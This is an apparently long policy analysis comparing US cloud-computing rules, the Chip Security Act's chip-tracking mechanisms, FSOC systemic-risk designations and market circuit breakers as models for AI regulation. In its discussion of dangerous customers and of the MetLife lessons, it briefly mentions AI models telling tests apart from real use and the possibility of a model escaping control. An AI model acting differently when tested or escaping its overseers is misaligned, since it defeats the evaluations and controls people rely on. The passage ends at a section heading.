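When the Treasury chooses a measure, it must consider whether that measure would have a "significant adverse systemic impact" on international payments. Unlike in the EU's AI Act, the systemic harm here would come from the government's own action. For example, if a corrupt bank handles a fifth of a region's payments, cutting it off overnight could leave honest firms unable to pay their staff.

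The cloud order kept the test of harm to legitimate business but dropped the reference to systemic impact. That was a mistake, because other companies build their services on rented servers. If a reseller hosts the software that runs a country's hospitals, closing its accounts would hurt many people who are not its customers. The secretary could still consider this as harm to legitimate business or as a foreign policy problem, but the order does not specifically require anyone to do so.

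Courts can sometimes enforce a duty to consider alternatives. In 2015 a federal judge blocked the Treasury's first attempt to cut off FBME, a Tanzanian bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, partly because the Treasury did not appear to have properly considered imposing conditions instead of a ban. The Treasury tried again with fuller reasons, and the court upheld the ban in 2017. A cloud provider would find it harder to rely on Executive Order 13984 itself, which states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so it would have to challenge the regulations that Commerce made under the order.

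### The January 2024 rule

The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, but the department took three years, publishing its proposal on 29 January 2024. The law firm Blank Rome describes three parts of the proposal. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to run identification programmes like those of banks, Commerce would gain the special measures, and providers would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The reporting duty came from a different order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

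A provider would have had to report a transaction to Commerce if it knew that a foreign person was training, or could be training, a large model whose "potential capabilities" could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately not looking. Reporting the transaction would not have stopped the training.

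Providers can measure the size of a training run much more easily than they can predict the model's abilities. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The provider can estimate this total from its billing records. But it usually cannot see the training data, so it may not know whether the customer is building a weather model or a hacking tool.

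Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the identification rules could be burdensome, and pointed out that the definition of cloud services was broad enough to include domain-name services and networks that deliver web content.

Consultation on the proposal closed in April 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), removing the basis for the reporting duty. Executive Order 13984 remained in force, and a March 2026 notice still listed it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the rule since then.

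This delay also blocks the special measures, because Commerce cannot impose them until 180 days after it issues the final identification rules. Even if it issued those rules in early January 2027, it could not restrict an account under the order until early July. The wait gives providers time to identify their customers, but the order makes no exception for emergencies. If a foreign gang used rented American servers to attack a power grid during the wait, the government would need another legal authority, such as the sanctions that a 2015 order allows against named hackers.

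The administration has also tried to limit China's access to rented computing power by controlling where chips go. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries whose data centres Chinese companies use to train models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This approach does not require a finding that a particular cloud customer has attacked anyone.

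### The Chip Security Act's first requirement

Export restrictions on chips do little if a buyer in a permitted country can quietly resell the chips to China. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

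By early November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final bill with minimal changes (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. The details here come from the text Huizenga filed in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), so some may change.

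Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported chip the Act covers, broadly the advanced chips designed or marketed for data centres. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as a country under an American arms embargo. Commerce must first study the options, consult industry and independent experts, and report to Congress within 210 days.

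Supporters usually call this location verification, but a chip would not necessarily have to report its own location. Commerce could instead accept periodic audits at the customer's data centre, regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, or a "ping", in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a four-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network could also have caused the delay.

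Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits must be periodic but need not be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because a company that knew when the auditors were coming could borrow chips to replace the ones it had sold.

The June text also weakened the verification requirement in one respect. The committee's March version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's report. Those recommendations must be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technology leadership. Weak recommendations could therefore limit what the mandate requires.

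The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, controls that disable a chip outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to apply any mechanism to chips inside the United States.

### When further mechanisms become mandatory

The second stage begins with another study, due within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. Commerce must examine ways to stop people from tampering with chips or using them without authorisation. It must compare the costs and benefits of each method and check whether the method would slow the chips down or create new security holes. It must also estimate how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat each method on a large scale.

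If the secretary then decides that an enhanced mechanism is "appropriate", Commerce may require it on exported chips. The Act sets no other condition, so the secretary does not have to find that the first mechanisms failed, that smuggling continued or that the chips were contributing to a particular danger. Commerce could therefore add requirements even if the first ones were working well, and it would not have to add any if they were failing.

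A better condition would tie the second stage to evidence from the first. For example, Commerce could be required to consider stronger mechanisms whenever pings or audits left more than 2% of exported chips unaccounted for in a year. The final rule may already require exporters to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, so Commerce could have the data. Publishing the threshold might tempt exporters to hide missing chips, but the Act would make false reports punishable under existing export law.

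The timetable is slow. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027 and the first study of enhancements by the end of 2028. Commerce would have two years after completing that study to make an enhancement mandatory, so the rule might not come until the end of 2030. The last of the annual studies could lead to a rule as late as 2033. The 2025 Senate bill called for a study of further mechanisms within one year. Rehman complains that some of these deadlines fall after very powerful AI may arrive, though Commerce is free to move faster.

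### What tracking would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated in May that the committee's version would cost Commerce $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff. It also estimated that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law requires more detailed analysis.

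That second figure leaves out most of what chip makers would have to do. The budget office does not count conditions on export licences as mandates, because nobody has a right to a licence. It counted only the duty to give Commerce information on request, which applies to companies that do not need a licence. For example, if verification cost $100 a chip and companies exported three million chips a year, the bill would cost them $300 million annually, but the budget office's figure for mandates would stay the same.

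In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

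Nvidia has since undermined the argument that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November it said it would require certain foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can report the chips' location. Chip makers can still object to the cost, or argue that foreign customers will not trust a chip that reports to an American server. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in one of its chips. Nvidia can also cite its programme as a reason to leave tracking to industry, but the programme does not cover every foreign buyer, and the Act would apply however well voluntary tracking worked.

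In statements published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supporters argue that the Act would make smuggling harder and protect American industry. The Act could also help chip makers sell more, because Commerce would have to recommend whether it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If it did, a buyer in a country with a smuggling problem might get chips that Commerce would otherwise refuse to license.

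### Cost as a factor or a bar

Under the cloud order, the secretary must consider cost, but a high cost does not prevent action. Suppose a ban on accounts from one country would cost American providers $400 million in sales and prevent an estimated $300 million in damage from attacks. The secretary could still impose it, perhaps because the damage estimate was uncertain or the attacks threatened military networks. A rule against any measure whose costs exceeded its benefits would forbid the ban.

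The Chip Security Act comes closer to setting a bar at its first stage, because the mechanisms Commerce recommends must be cost-effective. That test compares mechanisms with each other but does not measure whether detecting diverted shipments is worth the cost. If pings cost $60 million a year and exposed 300 diverted shipments, each detection would cost $200,000. If audits cost $300 million and exposed 400, each would cost $750,000. Pings would be more cost-effective, even though audits would expose 100 more shipments.

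At the second stage, Commerce must study costs but can act on its view of what is "appropriate". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate if "appropriate and necessary" had to give at least some consideration to cost. A chip maker would struggle to use that precedent because the Act exempts its rules from ordinary judicial review, as export controls already are.

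The Act's strictest conditions apply to waiving its requirements. The secretary must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of such requirements. Congress must also receive a "detailed quantitative analysis" at least 30 days before the waiver. Increasing the burden on chip makers would require only a judgement of what is appropriate. The waiver conditions will discourage waivers granted as favours, but they also mean that high costs alone could never justify one.

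### Dangerous customers and dangerous models

Commerce can base a finding about a cloud customer on records showing which accounts sent the attack traffic, who paid for them, and whether the reseller ignored complaints. But a finding that a model is dangerous is partly a prediction about what it might do for future users, and it also depends on tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use.

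A finding about a country is less precise. If 50 of the 20,000 people in a country who rent American servers use them for attacks, Commerce might call that a significant number, and a ban would also cut off the other 19,950. For chips, the finding is mainly about location, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen breaks the rules even if it is used to forecast the weather, while a chip in Virginia can be used to train a model to attack power grids without breaking them. Commerce's June order against Anthropic had a similar problem because it restricted users by nationality.

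Neither design would have helped with July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI is an American company and the incident did not involve smuggled chips. The cloud order also would not apply to a foreign laboratory that trained a dangerous model without using American servers for cyberattacks. Unlike tests of finished models, compute controls can still slow down a hostile state before anyone knows what its models can do.

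The abandoned reporting duty could have connected the two kinds of finding. Commerce would have learned about large foreign training runs on American servers, and officials could then have decided which models to investigate. They would still have needed access to a model and a standard for judging it before calling it dangerous.

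## How US financial regulators single out firms as systemic risks

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of federal agency heads chaired by the Treasury secretary, can "designate" a nonbank company if trouble there could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. Congress created this power in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, after the insurer AIG and other firms outside the banking system helped spread the 2008 financial crisis. The Council has designated four companies, and none is still designated.

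### What the Council must show

Under section 5323 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Council can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company, or the company's size, activities or links with other firms, could threaten US financial stability. Congress did not define such a threat, so the Council has to define it. The power covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in finance. The Council therefore could not designate a typical AI developer, even if every large bank depended on its models.

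When deciding whether to designate a company, the Council must consider ten factors, many of which it can read from the company's accounts, such as its debts, assets and reliance on short-term borrowing. It must also consider "any other risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. One of the ten is how far other regulators already supervise the company, but the statute bases designation on risk and does not require the Council to find that those regulators have failed.

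As a last resort, the Council may ask the Federal Reserve to examine a company if it cannot judge the company from reports, public information and talks with its managers. The European Commission has a similar power to evaluate an AI model when documents are not enough.

The Council can designate a company only if two-thirds of its voting members agree, including the chair, the Treasury secretary, who can therefore block any designation. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes. The Council must first send the company a written explanation. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which must take place within another 30 days, and the Council then has 60 days to decide. In an emergency the Council can skip these steps by another two-thirds vote, but the company can still get a hearing within 25 days. The Council must also consult the company's main regulator, if there is one,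 before any final decision.

A designated company can ask a federal court to cancel its designation as "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, judges check the agency's reasoning but do not decide the question afresh. Anthropic could not make this argument under export-control law in June 2026.

The Council must also review each designation at least once a year. Ending a designation takes the same two-thirds vote and the chair's agreement, so a company stays designated even if six of the ten members want to end it.

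### Four companies and how they left

The Council designated AIG and GE Capital (General Electric's lending arm) in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. Only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Dinwoodie (2024) told a House committee that the Council had released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

GE Capital lost its designation as a systemic risk by shrinking. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) describes the Council's concerns three years earlier, when GE Capital was the largest American issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate borrowing, with $43 billion outstanding. Money market funds held much of it. If GE Capital failed to pay, those funds could lose money and face withdrawals, and large banks that borrowed in the same markets could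 lose funding too. GE Capital might also have had to sell assets quickly, lowering the value of similar assets at other firms.

GE Capital could reduce each of these dangers. In early 2015 it began meeting the Council's staff about how its plans might reduce the risk, and in April General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. GE said it had signed $180 billion of deals within 14 months. By the time of its release, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and its short-term funding by 86%, according to Mondaq. It had also stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. The Federal Reserve helped by postponing some of its new requirements until January 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center described as a kind of "suspended designation". The Council released the company in June 2016, three months after starting its third annual review.

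Designation was probably not the only reason for the sales, since General Electric said it wanted to concentrate on industry. But the early meetings suggest that the company planned them partly to end its designation. The Council had told it which features made it dangerous, and the yearly review gave it a deadline for changing them. Some of the business also moved to firms that the Federal Reserve already supervised. Goldman Sachs, for example, took over GE Capital's remaining American deposits.

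Prudential's release is harder to attribute to anything the company did, because it had more assets in 2018 than when the Council designated it. The Council, under a new chair but the same guidance, had changed its assessment of the danger.

### Why MetLife won

MetLife learned in July 2013 that it was under review, after the Council had completed two earlier stages in secret. Over the following year the company met the Council's staff twelve times and handed over more than 21,000 pages. The Council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife on 18 December 2014, 17 months after the first notice.

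Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, cancelled MetLife's designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). MetLife had argued that it was not eligible because over 30% of its assets were abroad and foreign business did not count as "financial". Collyer rejected that argument but found three faults in how the Council reached its decision.

The Council lost one point in court over the likelihood of distress. Its 2012 guidance had sorted the statutory factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could replace the company's services) to judge how much damage the company's distress could do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing supervision to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, the Council used all six to measure damage and declined to assess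 how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy, but it has to admit the change and give good reasons. The Council's lawyers insisted in court that nothing had changed. The Council might have won this point if its decision had acknowledged and defended the change, since the statute does not expressly require an estimate of likelihood.

The Council also failed to show how large the damage would be. The 2012 guidance defined a threat as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". The Council added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife got into trouble, including $30.6 billion that investors held in one type of MetLife-backed security. It did not estimate how much of this they would lose, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The Council also refused to deduct $48.7 billion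 of collateral, the assets that lenders could keep if MetLife did not pay. It replied that lenders would sell the collateral and push down prices, which would spread the harm another way. That is plausible, but the Council did not estimate that harm either.

The remaining fault was the Council's refusal to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court read a duty to consider cost into the words "appropriate and necessary". The Dodd-Frank Act also uses the word "appropriate", but only in the clause on other "risk-related" factors, so Collyer had to explain how a cost could be a risk. She pointed to MetLife's argument, which the Council had never answered, that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken the company and make distress more likely.

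The Council objected that nobody could calculate the costs yet, because the Federal Reserve had not written its rules for insurers. Collyer answered that the Council had said the costs did not matter and had not offered to consider them later.

The reasoning on cost is the weakest part of the judgment. In the law at issue in *Michigan*, "appropriate" describes the decision to regulate, whereas in Dodd-Frank it describes the extra factors the Council may choose to add. The reasoning also covers only costs that make a company less safe, so the Council would not obviously have to count higher premiums for MetLife's customers. Collyer also did not require the benefits to exceed the costs.

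The Obama administration strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*). The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court settled the matter. The judgment still stands, but it does not bind other judges.

### Three rewrites of the guidance

The statute has stayed the same while the Council has repeatedly changed its own conditions for using it:

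| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the activity first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit test | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability, but not assessed for MetLife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |
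| New designations | Four | None | None | Not in force |

The 2019 guidance made designation a last resort. The Council would begin with an "activities-based approach", dealing with a risky practice wherever it occurs. If many investment funds relied on the same fragile kind of borrowing, for example, the Council would ask their regulator to tighten the rules for all of them. It would consider designating a single company only if this could not work or had not worked. The approach avoids burdening one firm but not its competitors, and it uses the knowledge of the agencies that already supervise the industry. But the Council can only recommend new rules to those agencies, which are free to refuse.

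Janet Yellen, Treasury secretary under President Biden, said in April 2023 that the 2019 conditions were "inappropriate hurdles" and that a designation could take six years, according to Fortune (2023). She also said some of the conditions rested on a mistaken view of how crises begin. Todd Harper, a Council member who had helped draft the Dodd-Frank Act, compared the guidance to an "endless game" in a speech published by NCUA (2023), the credit union regulator. In November 2023, the Council removed the activities-first rule, the cost-benefit test and the estimate of likelihood.

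After President Trump returned to office, the Council reversed course again. Its staff presented possible revisions on 11 December 2025 (RegReport, *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms*, 2025), and on 25 March 2026 it published a proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (FSOC, 2026). The proposal would bring back all three conditions. The Council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, including costs to the wider economy, and would quantify both where it reasonably could.

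The proposal would also give a company or its regulators a chance to remove the danger. The Council would tell them what they could do and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. The FRONTIER Act would give AI developers a similar notice before a suspension. However, six months may be too short for a large restructuring. GE Capital was still completing its sales 14 months after announcing them, and under a strict deadline a company might offer promises when it would otherwise have made real changes.

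Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who supports the proposal, worked on MetLife's case as a private lawyer and now votes on the Council. He said a cost-benefit analysis would test whether bank-style supervision would reduce the risk a company posed, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. That is a good reason to do some such analysis, since rules written for banks may suit an insurer badly.

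The Council discussed public comments on 15 July and said it would keep working towards a final version of the guidance (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). An account of its next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention the guidance. The 2023 version therefore still appears to be in force, although the Council's current leaders have rejected its main ideas.

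Congress may write one condition for designation into law. The House passed the *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* by voice vote in February 2026, and the bill went to a Senate committee. Before voting on a proposed designation, the Council would have to find that other action by the Council, the company or the company's regulator would be "impracticable or insufficient". The Council could predict that these alternatives would fail without trying them, and it could waive the requirement in an emergency. The bill does not require a cost-benefit analysis. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, supports the bill in *Congress Takes Up FSOC Reform*, partly because the guidance has changed with each administration, and a statute would be harder to reverse.

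### Better decisions or an idle power

The Council made all four designations within 18 months, before it had any duty to consider costs. It has made none in the decade since the MetLife ruling. The stricter conditions may not be the only reason, since the Council has not designated any firms under the lenient 2023 guidance either.

The lenient version has barely been tested. Biden's appointees left office 14 months after adopting it, less time than the 17 months MetLife's designation took from the first notice. Since then the Treasury secretary, whose vote is essential, has wanted stricter conditions. The 2019 guidance was in force for longer under officials who might have used the power, because Yellen chaired the Council for almost three years before the Council replaced that guidance. If Yellen was right that a designation under it would take six years, no administration could have completed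 one in a single term, and the next chair could have stopped it. The 2019 conditions therefore probably did help keep the power from being used, mainly by making designation slower.

Nobody can say whether they improved the Council's decisions, because it never made a designation under them. The best argument that they would have is the MetLife case, where a serious attempt to estimate losses would have exposed the gaps that Collyer found. The Council did use the softer route in 2020, when it reviewed the mortgage market and urged the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, to make sure both held enough capital. But a recommendation is more effective if stronger action may follow, and the law firm Debevoise expects in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the new proposal will reduce the threat of designation.

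The estimate of a firm's chance of collapse is the condition most likely to decide a case. Suppose supervision would cost an insurer and its customers $500 million a year and halve the chance of a collapse that would cost the economy $200 billion. If the chance of collapse is 1% a year, supervision saves an expected $1 billion a year and passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance is 0.4%, supervision saves an expected $400 million a year and fails. The Council would have to distinguish an insurer that collapses once in 100 years from one that collapses once in 250, and no company has a long enough record to tell them apart.

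Market prices are little help because they tend to look reassuring until late. AIG kept a high credit rating until the day before its rescue in September 2008. The 2026 proposal partly allows for this by having the Council assume a weak economy and industry-wide stress, without having to find that distress was reasonably likely. But the Council would then need to account for how rarely such conditions occur. If the insurer has a 20% chance of collapsing in a crisis, and a crisis comes once in 20 years, the annual chance is 1%. If officials mistakenly used 20% as the annual chance, the expected saving would rise from $1 billion to $20 billion, and nearly any large firm would pass.

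### What could work for AI

A designation that takes 17 months would come too late for an AI model that its developer replaces after six. The Council avoids this problem by designating companies, so its supervision continues when their products change. The EU instead assigns systemic-risk status to individual AI models. An AI regulator could designate developers for continuing supervision and keep a separate, faster power to act on a dangerous model.

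GE Capital's exit would be harder for an AI developer to copy. GE Capital could sell its loans, but a developer cannot sell a model's ability to write malicious code or recall weights the public has already downloaded. A useful exit condition would have to name things a developer can change, such as its security, its safeguards or who may use the model. Reviews would probably also need to happen more than once a year.

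The MetLife ruling also shows that an agency that publishes a test can lose in court if it departs from that test without saying so. If a US regulator announced that it would measure how likely a model was to escape control, and then restricted one because of the damage an escape could do, a court could cancel the order on the same ground. The regulator should still publish a test, because companies need to know what to avoid. It should also say when it changes the test, as it will often have to while the science is still developing.

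AI has no close equivalent to the Council's financial data. The Council knew how much GE Capital had borrowed, for how long and from what kinds of investor, and financial firms fail often enough for economists to build statistical models of default. Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger, test results depend on how hard the testers try, and there are too few serious AI incidents to give a reliable failure rate. Even with its financial records, the Council could not satisfy a judge, so an AI regulator that had to prove that benefits exceeded costs might never act. It would be more realistic to require the regulator to consider costs, publish a range of estimates and explain its decision.

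Interconnectedness and substitutability should be easier to measure. Developers could report how many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on each model, and those customers could test how long it would take them to switch to another. The regulator would then know roughly how much harm the loss of a model would cause, including a loss caused by its own shutdown order. The regulator would still need other evidence to judge whether the model was likely to attack anyone.

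## How markets behave when a trigger is near

A trigger can cause disruption before anyone uses it. People who expect a restriction have a reason to act early to escape it, and if many do so at once, they may cause the emergency it was meant to contain. Economists have studied such anticipatory runs in finance, where prices and withdrawals are recorded daily. Two episodes are especially useful because regulators had published the threshold as a number, so investors could see how close it was.

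### The 30% line in American money market funds

A money market fund invests its investors' cash in short-term debt. Investors can normally withdraw on any working day, so they treat the fund much like a bank account. "Prime" funds lend mainly to companies and banks, whose debt can be hard to sell in a crisis. In September 2008, one prime fund's losses on Lehman Brothers' debt set off withdrawals from many others.

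The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, adopted a rule in 2014 to make such runs less likely. From October 2016, if a prime fund's weekly liquid assets, the share it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30%, its board could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge investors up to 2% to withdraw. Funds also had to publish the percentage every day. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, and Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to get out before a fund could lock them in.

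In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, company treasurers and other institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds in two weeks, about 30% of what they held there. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) examined whether the 30% line for weekly liquid assets had made the run worse. They compared each institutional prime fund's daily flows with its latest published figure for those assets, both in a normal period (6 February to 6 March) and during the crisis (9 to 20 March). They controlled for each fund's size, age, yield, fees, links to a bank and mix of assets.

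In the normal period, a fund's liquid assets made no difference to withdrawals. In the crisis, a fund with 6.5 percentage points less in liquid assets lost an extra 0.9% of its money each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was larger near the trigger. Among funds with less than 40% in liquid assets, the same gap went with an extra loss of about 2% a day, a third more than among funds with over 50%.

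Two findings suggest that investors were reacting to the rule, not just to a fear that funds would run out of cash. Investors with that fear should have cared even more about daily liquid assets, the share a fund could turn into cash overnight. That share had no effect on withdrawals, and the rule attached no restriction to it. Li and colleagues also looked at the 2008 run, which was about as large and as fast but came before the rule. The link between liquid assets and withdrawals was only a seventh as strong then, and it did not grow near 30%.

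Withdrawals also reduce a fund's liquid assets, so they could be causing low liquidity rather than resulting from it. To account for this, Li and colleagues used debt that funds had bought before the crisis and that matured during it, because the withdrawals could not have affected those maturity dates. Funds that gained liquidity this way still had smaller withdrawals.

The comparison with 2008 is weaker than it looks, because funds did not publish daily liquidity figures then and investors had no threshold to watch. Li and colleagues accept that daily publication may have strengthened the incentive to run in 2020. The pandemic started the run, and the rule at most made it worse. Even so, the evidence that the threshold mattered is strong, because investors reacted to the one liquidity figure that could lead a fund to block their withdrawals.

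The line changed fund managers' behaviour too. They held on to cash they could have paid out, because paying it out would have taken them closer to 30%. Some sold longer-term debt into a nearly frozen market instead. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion of assets from one of its own funds to keep it above the line, according to the Cato Institute, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its own. The rule therefore discouraged funds from using their reserves in the kind of crisis the reserves were for. Only one fund fell below 30%. It did not restrict withdrawals, but investors kept leaving and it later closed.

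The run stopped after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve began lending banks money to buy the funds' assets. Funds with the least liquidity recovered most. Offshore dollar funds, which held similar assets but could not use the scheme, recovered more slowly.

### What replaced the line

In July 2023 the SEC abolished money market funds' power to suspend withdrawals temporarily and removed the link between fees and weekly liquid assets, although no fund had suspended withdrawals or charged a fee in March 2020. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge departing investors a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund's assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The board of any prime fund may also choose to charge a fee.

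The 5% threshold is also published, but it is much harder to anticipate. Investors could see the previous day's liquid assets and guess whether a fund would soon reach 30%, but they cannot easily guess how much thousands of other investors will withdraw today. A fee is also less frightening than a suspension, because a treasurer who has to pay wages tomorrow can accept a small charge but cannot wait ten days.

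Fund companies had about a year to prepare for the mandatory fee, and many used that time to leave the market. ICI's *Sold Under False Pretenses* reports that the number of institutional prime funds fell from 35 in June 2023 to 14 on 2 October 2024, when the fee took effect. Most of the publicly offered funds left near the end. The SEC's *Money Market Funds Statistics* (2024) listed 25 in June 2024, and by October the SEC counted eight. ICI, whose members run such funds, regards this as serious damage. But the funds closed, merged or converted in an orderly way, and most of the money in the public ones stayed in institutional prime funds. People still acted before the fee took effect, but the long notice gave them time to do so without a panic.

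### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading across a stock market after a large fall, so that investors can gather information before they trade again. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent year. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both levels on the first day, hitting 7% after only seven minutes of trading following the halt. It reached both again on 7 January, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the breaker that day, as Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported.

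*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a model with two kinds of investor, in which the more optimistic kind borrows to buy shares. In ordinary trading, the price is roughly an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimists value a share at 100 and hold 80% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90, the price is about 98.

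If the market closes, the optimists cannot sell when bad news arrives, so they cannot safely owe money. They have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and the pessimists will pay only 90 for them. Optimists who expect a closure therefore start selling early. Their sales push the price towards the threshold, which makes a closure more likely and gives the others more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect. It is strongest when pessimists are few. If they held 80% of the wealth, the price would already be 92, and a closure would lower it by only two points.

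This can mislead regulators who choose a threshold from past data. In an early version of the work, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) point out that a record from years without a breaker will understate how often the market reaches the threshold once there is one. A level that looks safely remote may turn out to be too tight.

The researchers tested the model on trading between 2013 and 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track large American companies' shares. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared the American breaker's threshold, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further sharp falls became more likely. The model leaves out panic and missing information, the main reasons for having a breaker, so it measures the harms of a halt better than the benefits. In the 2024 version, a breaker can make investors better or worse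 off overall, depending partly on how much of their trading is misguided speculation.

China's two bad days cannot prove the model right, since prices might have fallen anyway. But something similar had already happened in America on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5%, halted trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the day's loss reached 550 points, about 7%, which closed the market for the day. American regulators then replaced these thresholds with much wider ones, but China later chose almost the same levels as the original pair.

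The wider American breaker seems to have worked better. It now halts trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% and again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%. In March 2020 the market fell 7% on four days but never reached 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, concluded that the breaker had relieved pressure on the market. Global Trading reported that the federation's study found generally better trading conditions after the halts than before them, and no magnet effect in the run-up. The federation has an interest in defending its members' safeguards. Chen also saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts, so it might have recovered without them.

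Evidence from other countries is mixed. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. Price movements accelerated before the limit, as the magnet effect predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable. A breaker can apparently attract prices without causing a rush to trade. The spacing of the thresholds probably matters. After the first halt, American traders had another six percentage points before the next halt, while Chinese traders had only two before the market closed for the day.

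### How far the analogy holds for AI

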